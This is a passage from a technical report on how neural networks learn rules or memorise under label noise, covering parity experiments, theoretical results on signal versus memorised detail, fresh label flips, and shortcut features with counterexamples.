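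With clean labels, transformers could learn the 40-bit rule from 2,500 examples, but every run with 1,000 memorised. The actual switching size is therefore between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, compared with an idealised size of about 17. Some of the deeper transformers still memorised with 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results from transformers when five bits out of 100 were relevant.

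The ranking reverses when the label is the parity of all 40 bits. LSTMs learned this rule easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the training labels. An LSTM can compute the parity by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues combined both kinds of rule in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits, where the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of four.

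| Network | Training accuracy | Unseen strings, parity of all bits | Unseen strings, parity of four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | Near 100% | 50% |
| Transformer | About 75% | 50% | Near 100% |

The LSTM learned one rule and memorised the examples of the other. The transformer learned the second rule but did not memorise the examples of the first, even though all the labels were correct. A network that cannot find the rule behind correct labels cannot distinguish them from random ones, so a network that ignores noise can also ignore valid examples of a rule it has difficulty learning.

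The transformer's advantage also depends on the form of the input. When Bhattamishra and colleagues varied the length of the strings by inserting irrelevant symbols, the two designs performed about equally well, and both failed on long strings.

### Does a preference for simple functions explain the tolerance?

One possible explanation is that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a rule is the chance that changing one randomly chosen bit changes the answer. It is 10% for a parity of four bits out of 40, 100% for a parity of all bits, and about 50% for a table of random answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on random labels until they had fitted all of them, and the transformers learned functions of much lower sensitivity. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to images and text in *Transformers Learn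 Low Sensitivity Functions*, and found that transformers were less sensitive to small random changes in the input than perceptrons, convolutional networks and LSTMs.

A preference for low sensitivity would favour the parity of four bits over a table of memorised labels, and would work against the parity of all bits. This fits the comparison with LSTMs, but it fits Paren's experiments less well. Half of the bits matter in those experiments, so the rule's sensitivity is about 50%, no lower than a random table's. Something else must have helped the transformer there, perhaps attention or the regularisation.

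Paren suggests that attention lets a transformer find the relevant positions quickly if the signal in each training step is strong enough compared with the noise. Nobody has tested this on Paren's networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that their own explanation, low sensitivity, does not directly account for the success on parity. They also did not find that transformers ended with less sensitive functions than LSTMs on two collections of film reviews.

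### Flipped inputs instead of flipped labels

Errors can also occur in the input. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean bit string, then flipped each bit independently with probability p. They trained the network on the corrupted strings with the original labels and tested whether it had learned the rule for clean strings.

For a parity rule, this amounts to label noise at a higher rate. An even number of flips among the k relevant bits leaves the parity unchanged, and an odd number reverses it. The average of (−1) raised to the number of flips is (1−2p)ᵏ, because each bit contributes a factor of 1−2p. The label is therefore wrong for the damaged string with probability

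η = ½(1 − (1−2p)ᵏ).

| Flip rate of each input bit, p | Resulting label flip rate, 4 relevant bits | Resulting label flip rate, 8 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 41.6% |
| 20% | 43.5% | 49.2% |

Label noise multiplies the correlation between the parity and the label by 1−2η, however many bits the parity uses. Input noise multiplies it by 1−2p for each relevant bit, so even a small error rate per bit removes nearly all of the correlation for long parities.

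Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level on 5,000 strings of 20 bits, where only four of the bits were relevant to the label. With clean labels, transformers and LSTMs succeeded about equally often, although many runs of both failed. When some labels were flipped, some transformers still learned the rule, but almost no LSTMs did. Neither size nor dropout is likely to explain the difference, because the networks were of similar size, with a median of about 33,000 weights for the transformers and 47,000 for the LSTMs, and both used dropout of 5% or 10%.

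For most other rules, input noise can make a wrong rule the best predictor of the training labels. Suppose the label is 1 only when two particular bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with 30% probability. A damaged string that shows 11 was really 11 only 49% of the time, and strings that show any other combination are even less likely to have been 11, so the best prediction for damaged strings is always 0. Uniform label noise at any rate below 50% would leave the true rule as the best predictor.

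Parity is an exception because the best rule for damaged strings is still parity. The same is true of majority vote on an odd number of bits. Peters and colleagues warn that the transformers' success on these standard test cases is therefore unrepresentative.

Transformers trained on 3,200 random rules, each depending on some of the bits in a 10-bit string, predicted the labels of damaged strings almost as well as possible, with little memorisation, but usually failed to learn the true rule. They learned it only when it was nearly the same as the best rule for damaged strings. The two rules usually coincided at bit flip rates below about 10%, so this failure requires fairly heavy noise.

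In these cases the simpler rule was often the better predictor, so any network that fitted the training data well would have learned it. To test whether a preference for simplicity also affects what networks learn, Peters and colleagues looked for a rule that was almost as accurate on damaged strings as its simpler competitor. They chose one in which the label is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. At a bit flip rate of 20%, the best rule for damaged strings gives the label 1 when two, three or four of those bits are 1. By direct calculation, this rule is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the original on damaged strings, and it is wrong on 11% of clean ones.

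The transformers moved towards the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised the training set. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, which is good evidence that the preference for simplicity had kept them from learning it. The penalty is hard to use in practice because it worked only for a narrow range of strengths and did not help on another rule whose simpler competitor was a much better predictor.

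More training data would not correct this kind of error, and a test set corrupted in the same way would not reveal it. The same is true of mistakes that human labellers share.

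## Mathematical analysis of a network learning one signal

In the image and parity experiments, networks usually learned the feature first and memorised flipped labels later. Liu and Lu found that in modular addition, networks could fit the flipped labels first. Theorists have studied what determines the order in a much simpler setting, where they can calculate how each training step changes the weights. The data contain a single feature, and each example also has random detail that the network can use to identify that example.

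### The signal and the detail

Each input has two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch carries the signal, a fixed vector μ when the true label is +1 and −μ when it is −1. The other carries detail, d random numbers with standard deviation σ that differ for every example and are unrelated to the label. In a photograph, the signal might be the shape of a wing and the detail the exact pattern of clouds behind it. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed this kind of model with clean labels, and later papers added flipped ones. The papers call the random patch "noise", but this report calls it "detail" to distinguish it from label noise.

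The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two patches:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

With a signal of length 20, 2,000 dimensions and σ = 1, the detail patch has a length of about 45 and the ratio is 0.45. The signal can still be useful at a low ratio because all n training examples share it, whereas each detail patch occurs in only one. The quantity n·SNR² therefore matters more than the ratio alone.

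The network has one trained layer of filters, half of them assigned to the label +1 and half to −1. Each filter is a list of d weights. The network multiplies a filter by each patch, sums the products and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is the average response of the +1 filters minus that of the −1 filters, and the sign of the output is the predicted label.

Training can only add multiples of the signal and of the training examples' detail patches to a filter, because the gradient contains nothing else. After any number of steps, a filter w therefore has the form

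w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is its random starting value, ξᵢ is the detail patch of example i, and the sign is that of the filter's label. The signal coefficient γ measures how strongly the filter has learned the signal. The memorisation coefficient ρᵢ measures how strongly it has stored example i. In many dimensions, random patches are almost perpendicular to each other, so storing one hardly changes the response to the rest. Researchers can thus read learning and memorisation directly from the weights, which they cannot do in a network trained on photographs.

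### Signal first, flipped labels later

The margin of a training example is the network's output multiplied by the given label, so it is positive when the network fits that label. With the usual logistic loss, an example with margin z pushes on the weights with strength 1/(1 + eᶻ). All outputs start close to zero, so every example initially pushes with a strength of about one half. Clean examples push the signal coefficient up and flipped ones push it down, so the net push is proportional to 1−2η. Only example i pushes on example i's memorisation coefficient. By a rough calculation from these rules, the signal's contribution to the output initially grows about n(1−2η)·SNR² times as fast as the contribution of any one example's stored detail.

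Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that training with label noise goes through two stages. By the end of the first, the signal coefficients are larger than all the memorisation coefficients. At that point, the network fits every clean example and predicts the true label for every flipped example.

In the second stage, the clean examples push the signal coefficient up less strongly because the network already fits them. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels are flipped, and that the margin is 3 on the clean examples and −3 on the flipped ones. Each clean example pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each flipped one with 0.95. The 90 clean examples have a combined strength of 4.3, against 9.5 for the 10 flipped ones, so the net push on the coefficient is downward.

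If the network could not memorise, the signal would settle where the pushes from clean and flipped examples balance, at an output of ln((1−η)/η), which is 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped. But each flipped example also pushes the network to memorise its own detail, and nothing opposes that push. The memorisation coefficients of the flipped examples grow until, for at least a fixed share of them, the memorised detail outweighs the signal and the network outputs the given label. The signal coefficient may fall for a while, but Han and colleagues prove that it never reaches zero. As it falls, the margins of the clean and flipped examples move closer together, and the clean majority again pushes harder on the signal.

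The proof holds under these conditions:

- The product n·SNR² is of constant order, meaning that it neither vanishes nor grows without limit as the problem gets larger. It must also exceed some constant, so that the signal leads at first.
- The flip rates of the two classes are constants between zero and one half.
- The number of dimensions is larger than n² by a logarithmic factor, so that the detail patches barely overlap.
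- The starting weights and the training steps are small, and the number of filters is at least of the order of log n.

Two common remedies for label noise, early stopping and selecting examples by their loss, work in this model. If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is much larger than n. At that point, a loss threshold of ln 2 (the loss when the network outputs zero) also perfectly separates the clean examples from those with flipped labels. Nobody can calculate when to stop on real data, so Han and colleagues suggest using accuracy on held-out examples to decide.

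### How much the stored errors matter

The theorem also shows that the test error after full training is at least half the flip rate of the class with fewer flips. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped, the final network is wrong on at least 5% of test examples.

This bound depends on an unusual choice of test examples. Each test input contains the detail patch of a randomly chosen training example, with new random numbers added. Han and colleagues use this to represent spurious features, such as backgrounds, that occur in both training and test data without determining the label. With probability η, the reused patch comes from a flipped example. The test input's true label is independent of that patch, so it differs from the memorised label half of the time, which gives the factor of one half. With clean labels, the same network does well even on these test inputs, because its stored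 detail never outweighs the signal.

The stored errors should do far less harm on inputs with entirely new detail. A new patch overlaps slightly with each stored one, and for n examples in d dimensions these chance overlaps add up to about √(n/d) times a typical memorisation coefficient. With 100 examples in 2,000 dimensions, this factor is 0.22, so the overlaps would usually be too small to outweigh a signal coefficient similar in size to the memorisation coefficient. The theorem therefore establishes that the network stores the flipped labels, but not that this damages its predictions on ordinary new data.

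The synthetic experiment used these dimensions, with a signal of length 20, detail with σ = 1 and 10% of the labels flipped. Here n·SNR² is 20, so by the rough calculation the signal should initially grow about 16 times as fast as the stored detail. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on the flipped examples' given labels first dropped to zero and then rose. The largest signal coefficient was ahead at first, but the memorisation coefficients of the flipped examples later overtook it. Without flipped labels, the signal stayed ahead throughout. The pattern seems to hold somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions, since 2,000 dimensions are fewer than the 10,000 that n² alone would require.

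Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network, a standard deep convolutional design, on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the mislabelled images' true labels, then memorised the flipped ones, as in the digit experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes. A method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered background pixels at epochs 81 and 121. Throughout training, accuracy on ordinary test images was lower than with clean labels, so late memorisation cannot fully explain the gap.

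### When memorised flips do little harm

Theorists call it benign overfitting when a network fits every training label, wrong ones included, and still predicts new examples almost as well as possible. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that this happens in the same model, with the same network and fixed flips, if test inputs have new detail. The outcome depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d:

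- If n‖μ‖⁴ is larger than σ⁴d by a sufficient constant factor, the error on noisy test labels is at most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)). Since η is the lowest error possible on noisy labels, this network is close to perfect.
- If n‖μ‖⁴ is smaller than σ⁴d by a sufficient constant factor, the error is at least η + 0.1. At a flip rate of 10%, that means predicting the wrong true label for at least 12.5% of new inputs.

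The network fits the training set equally well in both cases, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them.

Kou and colleagues assume a weaker signal than Han and colleagues, with n·SNR² well below one. Memorised detail therefore dominates the network's output on training examples from the start, and the network fits flipped and clean examples at a similar pace. As a result, flips affect the signal differently than in Han and colleagues' analysis. The examples' effects on the signal coefficient stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so if the flip rate is below some small constant, the flipped minority cannot outweigh the clean majority and the coefficient keeps growing.

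A rough comparison explains how a network can rely on memory for its training examples and on the signal for new ones. If the response to a training example's own stored detail counts as 1, the response to the signal is about n·SNR², ignoring label flips and constant factors. A new input overlaps with the stored details only by chance, which produces a response of about √(n/d). The signal therefore has the larger effect on new inputs if n·SNR² is larger than √(n/d), which is the condition of Kou and colleagues in another form. The table gives three cases for 100 examples in a million dimensions, where √(n/d) is 0.01.

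| n·SNR² | Flipped training example, early in training | New input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Signal 10 times as strong as stored detail, so the network gives the true label | Signal 1,000 times as strong as the overlaps, so the network is right |
| 0.1 | Stored detail 10 times as strong as the signal, so the network gives the wrong label | Signal 10 times as strong as the overlaps, so the network is right |
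| 0.001 | Stored detail 1,000 times as strong as the signal, so the network gives the wrong label | Overlaps 10 times as strong as the signal, so the network is close to guessing |

In the middle row, a researcher who watched only the training examples would see memorisation from the start and might conclude that the network had not learned the feature. Whether the network first gives flipped examples their true labels is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on new data.

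Kou and colleagues tested the result in experiments with 20 training examples, 10% of labels flipped, between 100 and 1,100 dimensions, and signals of length 1 to 11. The network fitted the training set in every setting, but its test error was low only where the signal was strong enough for the number of dimensions. With a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions, the training loss went to zero and the error on noisy test labels reached 10%, the best possible value. In that run n·SNR² was 5, which is closer to the setting of Han and colleagues than to the weak signals in the proof. The run supports the view that the reused detail causes most of the final error in the two-stage theorem.

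Even when overfitting is benign, stopping early might help, because a network that does well after memorising the training set might have done better before. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes, from experiments on images, that large deep networks with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even under extensive label noise. Smaller or shallower networks and models with fixed features do get worse as they memorise, which is consistent with the steep late decline that Baygorrea and Gomes measured in a plain perceptron. In one of the paper's experiments, the networks had to tell cats from dogs while the random labels were on pictures of cars. Flipping labels on the cats and dogs would be a harder test, because in earlier image experiments wrong labels did less damage when they were on a different kind of image.

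### When the network never fits the noise

In the theorems so far, the network eventually fits the flipped labels if training continues. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved that in another setting the network never fits the noisy labels, even with unlimited neurons and training time. The setting is regression, where each label is a number. The true label is a weighted sum of the d input numbers, and label noise adds a random error to it once, before training. The best simple solution is the least-squares fit, which chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error.

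If the number of examples, n, exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, the network converges very close to the least-squares fit and does not fit the random errors. Its error beyond the unavoidable noise then shrinks in proportion to d/n.

When the starting weights are very small, neurons change direction much faster than they grow during the first phase of training. The labels and inputs of the examples that activate a neuron determine which way it turns. With few examples, the result depends heavily on the particular examples, and neurons can settle in many directions. If all the inputs are perpendicular to each other, n examples give about 2ⁿ possible directions. With many examples, the averages that steer the neurons approach their expected values, and only two directions remain, one along the true rule and one opposite to it.

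After this phase, even an infinitely wide network behaves as if it had two neurons. The neurons with positive output weights grow together until they reach the least-squares fit on one half of the data, and the others do the same on the other half. To fit the random errors, the network would need neurons pointing in other directions, but none are left. A set of weights that fits every label still exists, but training doesn't reach it. This loss of directions is specific to ReLU neurons and does not happen in the same way to neurons with a smooth response.

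The proof needs some artificial assumptions, such as that no input is nearly perpendicular to the true rule. Boursier and Flammarion dropped these assumptions in their experiments and still found the threshold. With 5 input dimensions, networks trained on small datasets fitted all the training labels, and their test error was much higher than that of least squares. Above about 3,000 examples, the networks stopped fitting the noise, and their test error came close to the noise level. With 10 dimensions, the threshold was near 25,000 examples. This is about eight times as high, as predicted if the threshold grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, but Boursier and Flammarion ran few experiments at that size. The test error stayed slightly above that of least squares because a few neurons had not turned fully and later fitted some individual points.

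The two-stage theorem requires more dimensions than the square of the number of examples, so almost every example has its own direction in which the network can store its label. This theorem instead requires more examples than the cube of the number of dimensions. Thousands of examples then share a few dimensions, and storing one label would disturb the predictions for many others.

The threshold resembles a switching size, because the network fits the noise below it and only the rule above it. But the threshold comes from how training moves the weights, not from a comparison of which solution is shorter or more efficient. It may help explain why some networks in the parity experiments ignored flipped labels, but the theorem does not cover those networks, because it concerns numerical labels and a linear rule. Boursier and Flammarion note that networks often do fit every label in classification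 tasks.

### Flips that change at every step

These results all concern fixed noise. Fresh noise redraws the flips at every step, so the network has no lasting wrong label to store. The noise also limits how firmly the network can store the correct label. When the output strongly favours that label, a step with the correct label pushes the output up only slightly, while a step with a flipped label pushes it down hard. The two effects balance at an output of ln((1−p)/p), where p is the flip rate at each step. At p = 10%, this output is 2.2, where nine upward pushes of 0.1 offset one downward push of 0.9.

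Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, showed that deliberately flipping correct labels at random during training can make a network generalise when training on the clean labels fails. They used the model with a signal patch and a detail patch, but with a weak signal and neurons that square their positive responses.

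With ordinary ReLU neurons, the signal and detail coefficients both grow at a roughly steady pace early on, so a slower signal still gains a proportional share. With squaring neurons, each coefficient grows in proportion to its current size, so a small difference in rate produces a very large difference in size. If stored detail grows at ten times the signal's rate, it will have grown a thousandfold by the time the signal has doubled. The network then fits the training set through detail alone, the examples stop driving weight updates, and the signal stays near its starting size. Huang and colleagues prove that, in this regime, standard training on clean labels brings the training loss as low as desired but leaves a test error of at least 24%.

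With fresh flips, the memorisation coefficients also grow first, but then fluctuate around a constant level. All examples continue to contribute to the updates, because the next flip always conflicts with part of what the network has memorised. A flip has its full effect on what the network has memorised about that example, whereas the signal is updated by the average over all n examples, most of which have the right label at any given step. The signal therefore keeps growing until it determines the output on new inputs. The test error falls to at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, while the training loss stays well above zero. The flip rate must be high enough for flips to occur regularly, but below a small constant so that they do not prevent the network from learning the signal. Reaching good test accuracy this way takes more steps than standard training needs to fit its training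 set.

In a simulation with 200 examples and 2,000 dimensions, standard training reached a loss near zero but predicted new examples poorly. With 10% fresh label flips, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5 and the test accuracy rose steadily. Huang and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images with added fine-grained visual noise. Fresh label flips improved test accuracy, more so when the images were noisier.

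The advantage of fresh flips may depend partly on the squaring neurons. Under Kou and colleagues' conditions, an ordinary ReLU network can learn some weak signals even from data with fixed flips, while a squaring network fails on signals of the same strength even with clean labels. If a network already learns the signal without fresh flips, there is less for them to correct.

### Smaller weights and fewer active neurons

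Fresh noise also changes the network's weights. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) proved that if the network misclassifies an example, a sufficiently small training step on that example shrinks the weights in every layer. The calculation is short for a single neuron with weights w that predicts the sign of w·x. A step of size s on an example with label y changes its squared length to

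‖w‖² + 2s·y(w·x) + s²‖x‖².

When the neuron is wrong, y(w·x) is negative, and for a small step this term outweighs the last one. Flipping a label that the network has learned always creates such a mistake, so new noise at each step keeps shrinking the weights. If the labels are entirely random at every step, a network may end up with weights close to zero or with neurons that no longer respond to any input.

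Moderate noise can improve predictions. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden neurons on only 240 examples to distinguish points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a slightly smaller cube inside it. With clean labels, the network fitted every training example but had a test error of 49%, close to guessing. With 10% fresh flips, training took longer, but the test error fell to 21% and a typical input activated 47 neurons instead of 94.

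On MNIST digits, 9% fresh flips reduced the share of active neurons from 25% to 6% and also lowered the test error. The CIFAR-10 experiment used label smoothing, which trains the network on a blend of the right label and all the others and so has the same average effect as fresh flips. It reduced the share of active neurons in the layer before the output from 46.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy stayed at about 92%, so a network with fewer active neurons is not always more accurate.

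*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects the shrinking weights to feature learning. A very wide network with ordinary starting weights can fit its data while each weight hardly moves. In this "lazy regime", the network recombines the random features it started with and learns no new ones. In the "rich regime", also called feature learning, the neurons change direction to match the data.

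A mathematical analysis shows how fresh label noise moves a network from the lazy regime to the rich one. The network has two layers and no ReLUs, and it learns a regression task in which a random amount is added to or subtracted from the label at each step. This noise makes each neuron's output weight move up and down. Each movement, in either direction, reduces the squared length of the neuron's input weights by roughly the square of that movement. The output weight ends up about where it started, but the reductions accumulate. Once the weights are small, the neurons turn towards the true rule and grow again, much as they do in a network that starts with small weights. The proof for this second phase leaves out the noise to keep the calculation manageable.

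In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels afresh during training improved test accuracy by around 1.5%. The networks trained with noise also kept more of their accuracy when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed a given share of the weights. None of the networks used weight decay, which shrinks weights as label noise does, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary training. The direct evidence for a change of regime comes from a network trained on only 64 images. Without noise, its loss closely followed that of a lazy approximation. With noise, the two losses diverged and the network's first-layer weights shrank.

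### What carries over to fixed noise

Fixed and fresh noise have nearly the same effect early in training. While the network's outputs are close to zero, a flipped label reduces the net update toward the signal by the same amount whether or not the label will change later. This net update is proportional to 1−2η in both cases. The network's early learning of the signal, as described in the two-stage theorem, therefore also occurs with fresh flips, provided that the signal is strong enough.

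If fresh noise makes 40% of labels wrong on each pass through the data, the right label is the more common one for about 97% of examples after 100 passes, so repetition can replace extra data. Under fixed noise, the same 40% of examples have the wrong label on every pass. A learner then needs more examples to find the feature, and more training on the same ones does not help.

The suppression of memorisation does not carry over to fixed label errors, because a fixed wrong label is the same at every training step. If fresh flips were added to a dataset that already had fixed errors, the network would still be pushed to memorise those errors. With 10% fresh flips, an example whose fixed label is wrong would still show that wrong label in nine steps out of ten, and the balance point would be an output of 2.2 in favour of the wrong answer. The added flips would limit how confidently the network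 could store the error, which might let a strong signal outweigh it, but the theorem of Huang and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that the underlying labels are correct.

The effect on the weights only partly carries over to fixed flips. The result of Cornacchia and colleagues applies to any misclassified example, so a fixed flip also shrinks the weights while the network still predicts that example's true label. The shrinking stops once the network has memorised the flip, and storing many exceptions requires larger weights, as the modular addition experiments showed. The mechanism of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also depends on persistent errors, and a network that can fit all its fixed labels eventually makes no errors.

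When a network sees each example only once, it makes no difference whether a label flip is permanent. The network never sees that example again, so memorising its wrong label can't lower the loss on any later step.

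## Two competing features and the number of counterexamples

So far, the main alternative to learning a feature has been memorising the labels. Training data often also contain a second feature that predicts most of the labels and is easier for the network to extract. Researchers call this second feature a shortcut, and the feature that the developer wants the network to learn is the intended feature. In a collection of photographs labelled as landbirds or waterbirds, for example, the intended feature is the bird itself, but the background may match the label in 95% of cases. A network that relies on the background does well on similar photographs but fails on a duck in a field.

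The two features divide the photographs into four groups:

| | Water in the background | Land in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Features agree | Counterexample |
| Landbird | Counterexample | Features agree |

If the training set contains only the two groups in which the features agree, its labels fit both features equally well. Researchers can tell which feature a network has learned by testing it on the other two groups, where the features predict opposite labels. They can also add examples from those groups to the training set, labelled by the intended feature. These counterexamples are the only training data that favour one feature over the other.

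Label noise makes counterexamples harder to distinguish from examples that fit the shortcut. A photograph of a duck on a lake contradicts the shortcut if its label is flipped, just as a clean counterexample does. With two classes, flipping a counterexample's label makes the label match the shortcut's prediction.

### Number sequences with a planted shortcut

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, measured how many counterexamples a network needs when all the labels are correct. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from 50,000 possible symbols, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. They used four intended features. They measured the difficulty of each feature as the number of bits a network needed to encode whether it was present in each of 200,000 sequences while learning to detect it.

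| Intended feature | Difficulty in bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 280 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal, anywhere in the sequence | 250,000 |

Each training set began with 200,000 sequences. Half had both features and the label 1, and half had neither and the label 0. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 of each of two kinds of counterexample. "Shortcut-only" sequences contained a 2 but not the intended feature and had the label 0, while "intended-only" sequences had the intended feature but no 2 and had the label 1. The researchers trained 1,191 small LSTM networks on different combinations. The test sequences used symbols that did not appear in training, so a network could not do well by memorising particular numbers.

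The result depended heavily on how hard the intended feature was to learn. The network learned to detect a 1 even when the training set had 10,000 sequences containing both features for every shortcut-only sequence. When the intended feature was a pair of equal neighbours, a one-to-one ratio was not enough. The network stopped relying on the shortcut, the 2, but it did not use the intended feature properly unless the training set also contained many sequences with only that feature.

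Adding a small number of counterexamples often moved the network to another shallow rule. With up to about 2,000 intended-only sequences (1% of the data), accuracy rose on sequences with the intended feature but stayed flat or fell on those without it. The network seemed to be switching from "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1". Intended-only sequences and sequences with neither feature both lack a 2, so only the intended feature separates them. If the network had been learning that feature, it would have begun to label the two kinds differently, but the difference in how often it labelled them 1 did not change. Above about 1%, accuracy on all four kinds of sequence rose together.

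A developer who tests only on sequences like the added counterexamples would miss this, because accuracy on those improves from the start.

Jha and colleagues kept the initial training set at 200,000 sequences, so they could not tell whether the threshold was a number of counterexamples (about 2,000) or a share of the data (about 1%). They also trained their networks from scratch on an artificial task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied language models already trained on large amounts of text. They again found that how easily a feature can be extracted helps predict whether the model will rely on a shortcut.

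### A strength rating for each feature

A 2026 experiment compared many more features and tested whether the number or the share of counterexamples matters. A researcher chose 37 properties of text, including its language, whether it contains source code, whether it uses capital letters and whether it makes false claims. Language models wrote most of the passages, and 663 pairs of properties could be combined in all four ways. For each pair, the researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two classes that either property could distinguish. For example, if the training classes were Spanish code and English prose, the test passages were Spanish prose and English code.

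The experiment measured the model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gives to the two classes. The unit is the nat. A preference of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1, and 20 nats to nearly 500 million to 1. Clear preferences were typically between 5 and 20 nats, although some were larger.

A single strength number for each feature predicted most of the results, much as ratings predict the results of chess games. The expected preference between two features is the difference between their strengths. When the researcher predicted each pair's winning feature using strengths calculated from the other pairs, the prediction was correct for 92% of pairs. The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. The strengths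 also depended on how the researcher trained the classifier, so a feature's strength may differ under another training method.

The researcher then added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, and found that their number mattered rather than their fraction of the training set. If this also holds for the networks of Jha and colleagues, the threshold they found would be better stated as 2,000 counterexamples than as 1% of the data. The networks and tasks in the two studies differ too much to tell.

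The researcher had serious doubts about the work, partly because an AI system carried out most of the experiments, sometimes misunderstood its instructions, and wrote code that nobody reviewed in detail. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The researcher worried most about the quality of the generated passages, having only spot-checked them. The ranking of features is better supported than most of the results because it was similar across several models and training methods.

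### Filling one of the two empty groups

The same experiment also tested training sets that included all of one counterexample group and none of the other. Adding the third group moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. The model then classified the fourth group by the intended feature in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger, and most failures involved behaviours such as lying. When the shortcut was leetspeak, adding the third group had hardly any effect.

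These failures are possible even with perfect labels because three groups do not determine the rule. Suppose the intended feature is code and the training set contains Spanish code, English code and English prose. The rule "code" fits all three groups, but so does "Spanish or code". The two rules differ only on Spanish prose, which the training set does not contain. Adding more English code cannot rule out "Spanish or code", so the outcome depends on which rule the network learns more readily.

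Jha and colleagues found the same limitation. With shortcut-only counterexamples alone, a network can fit every label by answering 1 only when the sequence has both the 2 and the intended feature. For the two hardest features, networks learned to classify three of the four kinds of sequence perfectly but did not reach high accuracy on intended-only sequences. When the intended feature was equal neighbours and training included at most ten intended-only sequences, adding any number of shortcut-only sequences did not improve accuracy on intended-only ones. This is a practical problem because one kind of counterexample is often much easier to produce than the other. A program can generate pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, whereas pairs that mean the same thing in different words usually have to come from people.

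### What random flips do to the evidence

None of the experiments so far in this section added label noise, but we can calculate its effect on an ideal learner. Suppose the learner knows the flip rate η and compares two explanations of the labels. Either they follow the intended feature, with a share η flipped at random, or they follow the shortcut, with the same share flipped. Where the features agree, each label is equally likely under both explanations, whether or not it was flipped, so these examples do not help the learner choose.

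On a counterexample, the two explanations predict opposite labels. If the given label matches the intended feature, the odds in favour of that feature rise by a factor of (1−η)/η. If the label is flipped, they fall by the same factor. Since the label is clean with probability 1−η, the average gain in log-odds is

(1−η) ln((1−η)/η) − η ln((1−η)/η) = (1−2η) ln((1−η)/η).

The table shows how many counterexamples it takes on average to offset an initial preference for the shortcut.

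| Flip rate η | Average evidence per counterexample, in nats | Counterexamples to offset 5 nats | Counterexamples to offset 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.50 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 3 | 11 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 6 | 24 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 15 | 59 |
| 40% | 0.081 | 62 | 247 |

If the learner knows that every label is clean, a single counterexample is enough to rule out the shortcut. At high flip rates, the required number grows roughly as 1/(1−2η)², as in the earlier calculation of how much data it takes to detect one feature.

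The absolute numbers are not predictions for real networks. A trained model's log-odds on a new passage are not the odds at which it starts to prefer one feature, and they also depend on how long it trains. Jha and colleagues found that thousands of clean counterexamples could be too few, because the network had to find the intended feature as well as prefer it. An ideal learner needs about 22 times as many counterexamples when the flip rate rises from 10% to 40%, and this relative increase is more likely to carry over to real networks.

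Label noise can also make a small set of counterexamples misleading by chance. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the probability that at least half of ten counterexamples carry the label the shortcut predicts is 3%. At a 40% flip rate, the probability is 37% for ten counterexamples and 3% for a hundred.

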